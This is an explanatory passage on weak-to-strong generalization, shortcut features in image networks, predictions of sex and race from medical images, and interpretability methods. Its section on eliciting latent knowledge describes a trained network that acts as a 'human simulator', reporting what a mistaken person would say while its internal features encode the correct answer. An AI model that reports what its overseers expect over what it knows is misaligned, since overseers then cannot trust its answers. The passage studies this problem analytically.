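### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

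The fox example shows that a student can benefit from failing to fit its labels. Charikar and colleagues turned this idea into an exact result in 2024, and Li and Cai (2026) state its simplest form in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. Error here is the squared difference between the output and the correct answer, averaged over all examples.

Suppose the trainer labels both foxes and otters as dogs, and foxes make up 5% of the photographs and otters 3%. Her label is 1 where it should be 0 on 8% of the photographs, so her average squared error is 0.08. The student has features for dogs and foxes but none for otters. After training as long as possible, it outputs 1 for dogs and foxes and 0 for everything else. Its error is 0.05, all from the foxes, which is 0.03 lower than the trainer's. It disagrees with her only about the otters, so its average squared difference from her labels is also 0.03.

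The student's improvement over its teacher equals the disagreement between them, which researchers call the misfit. Geometrically, the teacher's error has two parts at right angles to each other, and the student inherits only the part it can express. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of the two parts add up to the teacher's squared error.

The equality holds only if the student could give every correct answer with the right weights and has fitted the teacher's labels as closely as it can. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a related result for models that output probabilities: under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. These assumptions matter because a student that learned badly would also disagree with its teacher.

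### Learning a cue that the teacher can't use

A student may also learn something its teacher cannot. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) illustrates this with a dog's face and tail. Both help to identify a dog, but the tail is harder to learn because it is small or appears in fewer pictures. Suppose the teacher can recognise only faces. It labels a picture with a face and a tail correctly because of the face. A more capable student can learn from such pictures that tails also go with the label "dog", and can then recognise a dog from its tail alone.

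Oh and colleagues worked this out for artificial data in which mathematical patterns stand in for faces and tails. With plenty of examples, the student's error rate on new data fell almost to zero while it still disagreed with many of its training labels. If training continued until the student fitted all the labels, its error rate rose close to the teacher's.

This would not help with the foxes. On a picture that shows only a tail, the teacher in this example is right half the time, and its mistakes don't depend on the tail, so the student can average them out like random errors. But the trainer mislabels every fox, so nothing in her labels trains the student to separate foxes from dogs.

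### When the student's error is the square of the teacher's

Early stopping can in theory produce a much larger improvement. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies two-layer networks whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the weights that combine the resulting features. The set-up comes from earlier work by Medvedev and colleagues.

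The teacher has a limited number of neurons and gets the best possible training on correct answers, so its errors come only from its size. The student has an unlimited number of neurons and trains on the teacher's answers. We can describe these answers as a sum of many patterns, some simple and some complicated. By time *t*, the student has copied a share

1 − e^(−speed × *t*)

of each pattern. The speed is higher for simple patterns, just as the dog weight grew faster than the fox weight. If the correct answer is a simple pattern and the teacher's errors are spread over many complicated ones, the student can learn most of the correct answer before it learns much of the error. With no time limit, it reproduces the teacher exactly.

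Oliveira and Paquette scale the errors so that a network that always answers 0 has an error of 1. They show that the student's error can't be smaller than the square of the teacher's, and that if training stops at the right time, it can shrink at the same rate as that square. A student whose teacher has an error of 0.1 will have an error of at least 0.01, while one whose teacher has an error of 0.9 will have an error of at least 0.81. A poor teacher therefore leaves little room for improvement, and a teacher that has learned nothing, with an error of 1, leaves none.

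The result describes how the errors shrink as the number of input dimensions grows, so in practice the student's error might be several times the square. The proof is also about a formula that approximates the networks' errors. Oliveira and Paquette assume that real random networks behave the same way, and their simulations closely match the formula. If the correct answer combines simple and complicated patterns, the improvement may be smaller, because the best time to stop training is early for one pattern and late for another.

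### Limits on what a student can gain

More labels kept helping against random mistakes, but they can hurt a student with a single imperfect teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove this for simple models that add up weighted inputs. Their student and teacher have equal capacity, follow the same rule and train for as long as possible. The student still beats its teacher if the number of teacher-labelled examples is within a certain range, or in some cases either of two ranges. With too few examples, it doesn't learn enough of the correct pattern, and with too many it reproduces the teacher's errors. They also cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which more teacher labels eventually removed the student's advantage.

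A well-trained teacher imposes another limit. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines scaling laws, which describe how quickly errors fall as the number of training examples grows. For instance, if the error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, a hundred times as many examples cut it to a tenth.

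They found that a student can't improve on this rate if its teacher's settings are already the best possible. If the settings are poor and most of the teacher's error comes from being too sensitive to its particular training examples, a student with the right settings can always learn at a faster rate. In some cases, the student reaches the best possible rate even though more data would not improve the teacher. A student's success may therefore mean that better training would have improved the teacher. But this finding concerns only the rate, so a student could still have a fixed advantage over a well-trained teacher.

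Li and Cai show that accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing between teachers, although *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* concludes that a student needs a teacher with good accuracy. In Li and Cai's example, the teachers have the same average squared error, 5, in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can express the largest part of the teachers' error. Similarly, a trainer who mislabels 10% of all photographs at random is less accurate than one who mislabels only the foxes, but with enough photographs, a student that can recognise foxes and trains to the end will learn more from the first trainer.

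Telling which kind of mistake a teacher makes requires correct labels. Li and Cai prove this with two situations in which the correct answers differ, but the teacher gives the same answers in both, and so does its student. The teacher's squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25 in the first situation, compared with 11.25 and 8.25 in the second. The student disagrees with its teacher equally in both, so disagreement alone can't show which of them is closer to the truth, however many unlabelled examples are available. Li and Cai find that a fairly small set of correct labels may be enough, because only certain aspects of the correct answers are missing.

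### A network that could report more than its teacher knows

After 200 rounds, the student in the fox example calls a fox a dog, but its fox feature is still 1 for foxes and 0 for dogs. So the network still contains the information it needs to answer correctly. Extracting such information is a general problem that Burns and colleagues trace to Christiano and colleagues (2022), who called it eliciting latent knowledge. It is hardest when the model is more capable than the people questioning it, because they can't check its answers.

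Training on people's answers could produce two kinds of network. A "direct translator" reports what the network's internal features represent, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would say. If a person mistakes a photograph of a fox for a dog, the direct translator answers "not dog" and the human simulator answers "dog". The two networks give the same answer on every example the person gets right, so those examples can't favour either. On the examples the person gets wrong, training favours the simulator because its answers match the labels.

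A direct translator can be wrong. Burns and colleagues distinguish honesty, which means reporting what the model takes to be true, from truthfulness, which means reporting what is true. If the network had no feature that separated foxes from dogs, an honest report would still be wrong.

The experiments with small teachers offer limited reassurance about human simulators. The largest students copied fewer mistakes, but their teachers were small language models, whose mistakes the students may not have been able to represent easily. A model trained on human writing has already been trained extensively to predict what people will say, so Burns and colleagues warn that imitation may be a more serious problem when the teacher is a person.

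### Reading the answer from inside

Researchers can try to bypass the network's own answer by training a probe, a small classifier that uses the network's internal features and leaves the network unchanged. The classifier that identified dog breeds from the features of LLaVA's picture network was a probe, and it was trained on correct breed names.

A probe trained on a mistaken teacher's labels is itself a student. Li and Cai's analysis covers this case because it includes simple classifiers trained on fixed features. A probe fully trained on the fox trainer's labels would give the dog and fox features a weight of 1 each, so it would detect what she calls a dog.

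One remedy is to train the probe only on photographs that the trainer gets right. If she removes the foxes because she isn't sure about them, the fox weight never changes from 0, and the probe later classifies foxes correctly. But suppose the network also has a feature that is 1 whenever this trainer would say "dog". On the remaining photographs, this feature always has the same value as the dog feature. Both weights start at 0 and receive the same corrections, so both end at 0.5. For a fox, the dog feature is 0 and the trainer feature is 1, which gives an output of

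0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

The probe makes no mistakes on its training photographs, but it has learned an equal mixture of the direct translator and the human simulator.

The strength of each feature then determines the output. If the trainer feature had the value 2 instead of 1, its weight would grow twice as fast, and the output for a fox would be 0.8, or "dog". If it had the value 0.5, the output would be 0.2, or "not dog". A probe's accuracy on examples that people can label therefore doesn't show what it would output on the others.

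To find out, the researchers need examples on which the two features differ, with labels from a better source than the trainer. Here, a few foxes that a zoologist has identified would be enough. But Burns and colleagues are concerned with questions such as whether a million lines of complicated code are safe to run, and people could not reliably label even a few examples of that kind.

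## Can a network find differences that no expert had noticed?

A trainer can correctly label a picture that she can't judge, as the eye doctor did by taking each patient's sex from the hospital files. The small models that taught larger ones, by contrast, worked out their labels from the same questions and chess positions that their students saw. The hospital files contain no judgements about retinas, so the network has no misconceptions about retinas to copy. If it matches the files on new patients far more often than guessing would, the photographs must contain something that correlates with sex, whether or not any doctor has noticed it.

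### Sex in photographs of the retina

The best-known example comes from research on heart disease. Doctors estimate a patient's risk from facts such as age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, but they often lack some of these. At Google, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks to predict several of these facts from photographs of the retina, which show its blood vessels (*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, 2017). They used about 1.8 million photographs of 284,335 people. Most were patients of EyePACS, an American service that screens for diabetic eye disease, and the rest were volunteers in UK Biobank, a British health study. On 13,025 other people from the same two sources, the networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97.

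Most of these studies report the AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the probability that the network gives a higher "female" score to a woman picked at random from the test than to a man picked at random. Guessing gives 0.5, and a network that scores every woman above every man gets 1. Suppose three women score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three men score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The woman has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. With a cut-off of 0.5, the network would misclassify one woman and one man, so only 67% of its answers would be correct. The AUC is therefore different from the percentage of correct answers, and usually higher.

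Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, showed that doctors could train a network that did nearly as well without writing code. They used a Google service that automatically designed and trained a network on 173,819 photographs of 84,743 UK Biobank volunteers. On photographs of 728 other volunteers, the network had an AUC of 0.93 and was right 86.5% of the time. On 252 photographs from Moorfields, a specialist eye hospital, it was right 78.6% of the time. Many of the Moorfields patients had a disease affecting the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina. The network classified 69.4% of these patients correctly and 85.4% of the others. Calling everyone female would have been right 54% of the time.

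Sex is harder still to predict in patients at a general eye clinic. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) included photographs of any quality and patients with any eye disease from a hospital in Bern, and its network had an AUC of 0.80. The AUC rose to 0.90 with a different technique that scans the layers of the retina in 49 slices. *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a study in Singapore, took its labels from identity cards and found that its network did worse on people over 65. *Learning from small data* (Berk, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) and *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) used only a few thousand photographs.

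| Study | People photographed | Photographs used in training | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | British volunteers, American screening patients | 1.8 million | 0.97 |
| Korot and colleagues | British volunteers | 174,000 | 0.93 |
| Betzler and colleagues | Singapore residents aged 40 and over | 138,000 | 0.87 per photograph, 0.94 per person |
| Munk and colleagues | Swiss hospital patients | 103,000 | 0.80 |
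| Berk and colleagues | Canadian hospital patients and a public collection | About 2,500, including those for testing | Up to 0.72 |
| Delavari and colleagues | American patients with diabetic eye disease | 2,100 | 0.75 |

The largest collections also contained many of the healthiest eyes, so the table can't show how much of the decline comes from fewer photographs and how much from sicker patients.

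People do much worse at this task. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) trained a network that was right 82.9% of the time, then gave people the same task in an online quiz. More than 200 people completed it, including about 30 ophthalmologists. They read a tutorial on the angles between blood vessels, practised on 50 photographs with feedback, and then judged 50 more. On average they got 54% right, and the ophthalmologists did no better than the rest.

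Researchers had already reported average differences between men and women in the thickness of the retina, for instance, though they had not reached a consensus. But eye specialists had not thought that a photograph could reveal an individual patient's sex.

### Could something other than the eye explain the result?

A network can score well on new photographs without having learned anything about men's and women's eyes. This can happen through leakage, when information about the test patients gets into the training data. If a woman's left eye is in the training photographs and her right eye is in the test, the network might recognise something the two photographs share and repeat the label it learned for her. Korot, Munk, Betzler and Berk and their colleagues all guarded against this by never splitting one person's photographs between training and testing. Because both collections were anonymous,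 Korot and colleagues could not rule out that some UK Biobank volunteers were also Moorfields patients. Any such overlap would probably have raised the Moorfields score, which was the lower of the two.

A network may also learn to recognise the clinic. The review *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes networks that predicted pneumonia or COVID-19 partly by detecting which hospital had taken the X-ray. Knowing the hospital helps when one hospital has more cases than another. If one eye clinic treated mostly men, the tint of its camera would help predict sex. But UK Biobank used a single model of camera, and Moorfields used a different model from the same maker. On Moorfields patients without foveal disease, the network was almost as accurate as on the UK Biobank volunteers, which would be surprising if it relied on a quirk of one camera or clinic.

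Men and women at a clinic may also differ in age or in how ill they are. Delavari and colleagues selected men and women who were similar in age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of eye disease, and their network still reached an AUC of 0.75. This is well below 0.97, but they had little more than a thousandth as many training photographs, so the matching may not explain the lower score.

Body size is harder to rule out as an explanation. The networks of Poplin and colleagues could barely predict body-mass index, which relates weight to height. Their average error was 3.29 points, compared with 3.62 for always guessing the average, so build probably doesn't explain the result. But Delavari and colleagues did not match men and women for height or eye size. If men had larger eyes on average and a network detected this, its predictions would rest on a real difference in the photographs, though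 a less interesting one than a difference in the structure of the retina.

Dieck and colleagues report that ophthalmologists had wondered, not quite seriously, whether the network was detecting traces of mascara. The location of the signal makes this unlikely. When Dieck and colleagues covered small parts of each photograph in turn, covering the area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, usually changed the network's score most. Betzler and colleagues tested 649 photographs that did not show the disc, and the AUC fell to 0.69. In a sample that Munk and colleagues checked by hand, their network classified 145 of 206 photographs correctly when both the disc and the central retina were visible, but only 25 of 54 when they were not.

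### Race in X-rays and scans

The most surprising result of this kind is that networks can identify a patient's self-reported race from medical images. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks on images labelled with the race that patients had reported. They defined race as a social, political and legal construct, not as a measure of ancestry. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the networks had AUCs between 0.94 and 0.99, and between 0.91 and 0.98 when trained on one collection and tested on another. Networks could also distinguish Black from White patients in chest scans and, less accurately, in breast X-rays (AUC 0.81).

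Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from such images. Gichoya and colleagues rely mainly on this belief, but a later comparison supports it. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a chest X-ray model picked up significantly more information about patients' race and other demographic traits than human radiologists did.

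Gichoya and colleagues then looked for a simple explanation. They checked whether other facts about the patients could predict race without an image, and whether the networks could still predict race from images that lacked a suspected cue.

| Suspected cue | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 at most |
| Disease | Predict race from diagnoses alone | 0.61 at most |
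| Disease | Use only X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from these alone | 0.61 |
| Bone density | Remove the brightest parts of the X-ray | About 0.95 |
| Age, sex, disease and build | Predict race from all of these together | 0.65 at most |

They also damaged the images. Shrinking the X-rays to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the networks did better than chance. When a filter removed everything except fine detail, the radiologists on the team could not recognise the pictures as X-rays, but the networks still predicted race well. The networks usually did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with all of it. Blurring did more harm, reducing the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72.

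One result fits less well with the claim that disease doesn't matter. When Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on patients selected so that diseases were equally common in each racial group, its AUC was only 0.75. The drop is weak evidence that disease contributed, because the selection presumably also left fewer X-rays to train on.

### What later work found about the cause

The tests with damaged images showed that information about race was spread throughout the picture, but not what that information was. It might come from the patient's tissues or from the settings of the X-ray machine, which also affect the whole picture and could leave traces that survive cropping and shrinking.

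Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether the grey levels of an X-ray reveal race without any help from anatomy. Counting the pixels of each shade of grey and discarding their positions removes every shape from the picture. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, summarise the result as showing that these counts alone are enough to identify race. They also cite Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, for the finding that technical settings contribute a great deal, including the view position (whether the rays pass through the chest from the front or the back).

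Staff typically take X-rays from the front when a patient is too ill to stand. If patients of one racial group are sicker on average when they reach hospital, more of their X-rays will be from the front, and a network can predict race partly from the view. Gichoya and colleagues argued against technical explanations because two of their collections came from hospitals that X-rayed everyone in the same places with the same procedures, presumably regardless of race. Their networks also did well when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine. Neither argument rules out view position as an explanation, because a single hospital can take X-rays from both the front and the back.

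Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) tested such explanations in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*. They trained networks on ultrasound videos of the heart and varied the mix of patients to introduce a confounder, which is something that correlates with the label and also shows in the picture, so that a network can use it in place of the category itself. In one version, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the other patients were women. A network that recognised only sex, but did so perfectly, could then label every man White and every woman non-White and be right 80% of the time on a similar mix of patients.

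With equal numbers of men and women in each racial group, the AUC for race was 0.57. As the mix of men and women became more uneven, the AUC for race rose towards 0.84, the network's score for recognising sex. Changing the racial mix had little effect on predictions of sex. A network trained at one hospital predicted sex well at another, with an AUC of 0.85, but its AUCs for race there were only 0.63 to 0.71.

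We can estimate how much an ordinary imbalance between the sexes would help. For a cue that is either present or absent, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two groups' shares. At one of the hospitals, 58.5% of White patients and 54.1% of Black patients were men, so sex alone would give

0.5 + (0.585 − 0.541)/2 = 0.522.

That is barely better than guessing, but many such cues could add up. Duffy and colleagues predicted whether patients were White from their recorded illnesses alone, with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as networks trained on that hospital's videos did.

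This doesn't explain the chest X-ray results. Their AUCs were much higher and changed little between hospitals, and the obvious confounders accounted for only a small part of them. Given the later work, the way staff took the images probably explains some of the rest, but how much is unclear.

A network's ability to learn race also doesn't show that it uses race when diagnosing disease. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network only to recognise diseases, then trained a probe to predict race from its features. The probe's AUC was about 0.64, far lower than that of networks trained to recognise race. They also cite a finding by Glocker and colleagues, whose work includes *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, that networks trained on a single disease held roughly as much information about race as a network trained only on everyday photographs.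 Some of that information may therefore come from features that respond to almost any picture.

### The dispute over brain scans

Even a prediction that works on new people may not reveal two distinct kinds of person. In 2024, Ryali and colleagues reported using networks to find replicable sex differences in brain organisation. Lockhart, Fuentes and colleagues replied in *Not so binary or generalizable* (2025) that the networks had misclassified 18% of people outside the original sample, about average for such studies over the previous 12 years. An accuracy of 82% is still well above chance, so the scans evidently contain information about sex. Lockhart and colleagues dispute that this makes men's and women's brains categorically different.

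A calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose researchers take 36 independent measurements of each brain. On each measurement, men and women form bell curves of equal width whose centres are 0.3 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) apart. A cut-off halfway between the centres classifies 56% of people correctly. Adding up the measurements multiplies the separation by the square root of 36, to 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 standard deviations. A halfway cut-off on the total classifies 82% of people correctly, although men and women overlap heavily on every measurement and considerably on the total.

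The same caution applies to the retinal result. If a network's scores for men and women form two such curves, an AUC of 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of about 91%. The same conversion gives 85% for Korot and colleagues' network, whose actual accuracy was 86.5%. Even a very good network would therefore give some men scores typical of women.

The 2024 study also included a plot in which men and women formed two completely separate clusters. According to Lockhart and colleagues, the researchers had selected the measures that differed most between the men and women in their sample and plotted only those. Random numbers can produce the same effect. Suppose we give ten men and ten women a thousand random numbers each, keep the ten numbers on which the men exceed the women most, and add these up. The totals will very probably separate the men from the women, but the same ten numbers would be useless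 for separating another ten men and ten women.

Lockhart and colleagues also point to brain size as a confounder. Men's brains are larger on average, and size affects many other measurements, including those of the connections between regions. A network that had learned only to detect size would predict sex fairly well without finding any difference in how men's and women's brains are organised.

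### Predicting a label and finding its cause

The retinal result has survived most of these checks, so it is reasonable to conclude that retinal photographs contain information about sex that ophthalmologists were not using, and that networks can extract it. The records can still be wrong. In the test by Korot and colleagues, one photograph came from a person whose recorded sex differed from their genetic sex. The network's answer matched the genetic sex, but the researchers counted it as a mistake because they scored answers against the records. This single case proves little, because the network misclassified one photograph in seven overall.

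The race result also shows that the images contain information that predicts the label. It doesn't show that race is a biological category, because how hospitals treat people and which illnesses they develop can both leave traces in an image. Duffy and colleagues warn that careless reports of such predictions could spread the mistaken idea that it is one.

The same gap between prediction and cause affects the medical use of retinal photographs. Poplin and colleagues trained a network to predict from these photographs which UK Biobank volunteers would have a heart attack or similar event within five years. Its AUC was 0.70, close to the 0.72 of an established risk calculator. But age alone gave 0.66, and a network could estimate a volunteer's age from the photograph to within 3.26 years on average. The network may therefore have relied largely on recognising older people and used little information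 about the heart itself. Only 150 people in the test had such an event, so the difference between 0.66 and 0.70 is uncertain.

Knowing which parts of an image a network relies on doesn't reveal the cause either. Delavari and colleagues mapped the areas that most influenced their network. In patients with diabetic eye disease, these were near the centre of the retina for women and around the optic disc and outer vessels for men. The researchers suggest that the disease may develop differently in women and men, but acknowledge that the maps don't show which features or signs of disease the network used in those areas.

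Dieck and colleagues tested whether the network was detecting a patchwork of cells in women's retinas. Most women have two X chromosomes, but each cell uses only one, so their retinas mix cells that use one with cells that use the other. To test the idea, the researchers used photographs from women with Turner syndrome, who have only one X chromosome and therefore no patchwork. A network that relied on the patchwork should have classified them as men. The network classified 33 of the 36 photographs as female, and Dieck and colleagues rejected the idea. They did find that the angles between blood vessels differed between the sexes. In a later study, researchers identified further differences and taught them to ophthalmologists, but people who had learned about the angles in the quiz still did far worse than the network, which suggests that it was also using cues that nobody had identified.

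## What are the features that a network learns?

Khurshudov (2015), in *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*, gave a photograph of a leopard-print sofa to CaffeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which classified the sofa as a spotted cat. Other image recognition services also got it wrong, though one did so only after he turned the picture on its side. Yet networks of this type were good at telling leopards, jaguars and cheetahs apart, which Khurshudov said he couldn't do himself.

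Khurshudov looked up how jaguars, leopards and cheetahs differ. A jaguar is heavily built with a large jaw, and a cheetah is slim, with black lines running down from its eyes. A jaguar's coat has large rings with a small spot inside, a leopard's has smaller rings, and a cheetah's has plain spots. He guessed that the network used only the coat.

Training would favour identifying the animal by its coat, because it strengthens whatever reduces errors on the training pictures. The coat is visible when the animal is curled up or facing away, but the jaw often isn't. A convolutional network can also count matches for "spots" all over the picture without locating the legs. Khurshudov imagined a collection of 99 leopards and one leopard-print sofa. A network that labels every picture "leopard" is wrong about only 1% of them, so learning what a sofa looks like could improve its accuracy by one percentage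 point at most.

Leopards do have these spots, so someone who had never noticed the different kinds of ring could learn a fact about leopards from this network. Having spots isn't what makes an animal a leopard, though, just as having stripes didn't make the reptiles in Kripke's example tigers.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

A network can also rely on something that isn't part of the animal. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* describes a hypothetical network that uses snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. To add numbers to this example, suppose a collection has equally many photographs of each animal, and 95% of the wolves but only 5% of the huskies are on snow. Suppose also that the face identifies the animal correctly 80% of the time, with or without snow.

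Snow is 19 times as likely in a photograph of a wolf as in one of a husky, so it multiplies the odds of "wolf" by 19. A husky-like face divides them by 4. For a husky on snow with a typical face, the odds are

19 / 4 = 4.75 to 1,

or 83% in favour of "wolf". The snow outweighs the face whenever they conflict, so a network that has learned these odds always follows the snow. It classifies 95% of the photographs correctly, while a network that used only the face would get 80%.

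If we then test the network at a ski resort where every animal is on snow, it labels them all as wolves. With equal numbers of each animal, it is right half the time, whereas using the face would still have been right 80% of the time. Snow is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. Testing the network on photographs set aside from the original collection would not have revealed the problem, because snow predicts the label in those too. The networks that detected pneumonia partly by recognising the hospital had the same problem.

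The trainer could add photographs of huskies on snow. If 30% of the huskies were on snow, snow would multiply the odds of "wolf" by only 0.95 / 0.30 = 3.2, and a husky-like face would outweigh it. Khurshudov accepted that adding photographs of sofas would help with sofas, but said that people print patterns on all sorts of things, so there will always be another exception. Finding out that the network used snow would not teach anyone how wolves and huskies differ, as with the pine needles behind the wildcats.

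### Texture and shape

Two studies from 2018 tested whether networks rely on surfaces more than shapes. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled 40 silhouettes with the surfaces of other objects. For example, they gave a teapot the dimples of a golf ball and a camel the stripes of a zebra. People readily named the shapes, but VGG-19, a standard convolutional network, ranked the correct shape 209th of its 1,000 categories on average.

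The network was no better at naming the textures. Its top answer matched the shape for five pictures and the texture for four. When only its scores for those two categories were compared, the texture scored higher in 23 of the 40 pictures. The shape scored higher in 14 of the 20 pictures of man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 pictures of animals. In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, the same group later wrote that the networks had classified such pictures by texture, which is a stronger claim than a split of 23 to 17 supports.

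Another of their experiments gives clearer evidence that the networks used pieces of the outline but not how the pieces fitted together. The researchers took silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly and rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept many of the local edges. People's accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same answers as before. When the researchers kept the overall shape and changed the local edges, people had no difficulty and the networks failed.

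Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, including a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. The researchers then calculated

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People scored 95.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2% and ResNet-50, a newer convolutional network, 22.1%.

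They then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicted the label, and the network's shape bias rose to 81%. This network had the same design as the earlier one but different training images, which counts against Khurshudov's view that the design of convolutional networks was to blame for their reliance on texture.

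A network can do well on ordinary photographs without learning overall shapes. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, without information about how they fitted together. The correct label was among its five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10% of the painted ones. So small patches of a photograph carry a lot of information about everyday categories, although people rely mostly on shape. A trainer could learn this from the network, even if it's a fact about photographs as much as about the things in them.

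The shape-bias score has several weaknesses. It ignores answers that match neither cue, so a network that named nine shapes and one texture in 100 pictures and got the other 90 wrong would score 90%. Some of the textures also contain shapes. The texture for "bottle", for example, consists of many bottles side by side, and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives examples in which the outline of the object that supplied the texture is still visible. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background and leaving it only on the object raised ordinary networks' shape scores by as much as training on stylised pictures had raised them on the original test. The networks had not changed, so the score depends partly on how the test pictures are made.

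Some current networks still favour texture. In tests on small pictures, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image networks relied mostly on texture, while those trained with guidance from language relied much more on shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that training modelled on the development of human sight also leads networks to use shape. The 2026 audit of ImageNet offers indirect evidence about general models such as GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 lost much less accuracy than EfficientNetV2 on toys, drawings and other imitations, which usually keep an object's shape but not its surface. The preference for texture therefore seems to depend on what a network was trained on and how.

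### Looking inside the network

Tests like these can check only for features someone has already thought of. To find others, researchers examine the network's units, which may be single neurons or whole channels (a channel is one filter applied at every position).

Researchers can look for the training photographs that excite a unit most. But if these all show a dog with a tennis ball, the unit may respond to the dog, the ball or both. Feature visualization avoids this ambiguity by making a new picture. It starts from random noise and uses backpropagation to gradually change the pixels, instead of the weights, so that the unit's output rises. According to *Learned Features*, pictures made this way show edges and simple textures for early layers, and objects or parts of objects for late ones.

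Such a picture shows what excites a unit most, which may be unlike anything it responds to in ordinary photographs. It also leaves out what lowers the unit's output. In one network, wheels excited one unit most, while the picture that lowered its output most seemed to contain eyes. Researchers usually have to add constraints, such as allowing only small changes, to get a recognizable picture, so the result partly reflects their choices. Even then, many of the pictures match no human concept.

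Network dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces a person's impression of such pictures with a measurement. They used 60,000 images in which people had marked more than 1,000 concepts, from colours to street scenes, usually pixel by pixel. For each unit, they kept the areas of each image where its output was in its top 0.5%, and compared these with the areas people had marked:

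overlap = area in both / area in either.

If a channel picks out 300 pixels, a dog covers 500, and 100 pixels are in both, the overlap is 100 / (300 + 500 − 100) ≈ 0.14. A channel counted as a detector for a concept if its overlap was above 0.04, so a "dog detector" may miss most of the dog. In VGG trained on ImageNet, 95 channels counted as dog detectors. In one late layer, 193 of the 512 channels matched no concept.

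Those 193 channels might respond to something that no person has noticed, to a mixture of familiar things, or to a concept that nobody had marked in the images. Network dissection cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it only tests for concepts that people have already named.

Looking at single units may also miss some of what a network has learned. When Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced the channels of one layer with mixtures of them, without reducing the network's accuracy, fewer of the new channels matched a concept. The network had the same information, but it was spread across many channels.

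Dictionary methods search for features that are spread out in this way. They treat a feature as a direction, a particular combination of outputs from many neurons, so a layer can have more features than neurons. In the most common version, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the outputs of a layer. It learns a long list of directions, the dictionary, and has to rebuild the layer's outputs for each picture from as few of them as possible.

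Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three entries: whiskers (1, 0), wheels (0, 1) and snow (0.6, 0.8). A photograph produces the outputs (0.6, 0.8). These could come from whiskers at a strength of 0.6 plus wheels at 0.8, or from snow at a strength of 1. The method commonly penalizes the total strength of the entries it uses, which is 1.4 in the first case and 1 in the second, so it reports snow. This is usually sensible, because most photographs contain few of the things in the dictionary. But a photograph of a cat on a car could produce the same outputs, and the method would still report snow.

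A dictionary of features can rebuild a layer's outputs accurately and still describe a picture wrongly. Researchers also choose how many features the dictionary contains, and a longer one may split "snow" into several kinds. They then have to name each feature by looking at the pictures that activate it. Some features may have no name, which is why researchers have searched the chess program AlphaZero for concepts new to people.

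None of these methods shows by itself that the network uses a feature in its answers. To test this, researchers can change the feature inside the network. If weakening the snow direction changes the answer for a husky from "wolf" to "husky", the network was using it. Someone would still have to find out whether the feature has anything to do with actual wolves.

### Features that people cannot see

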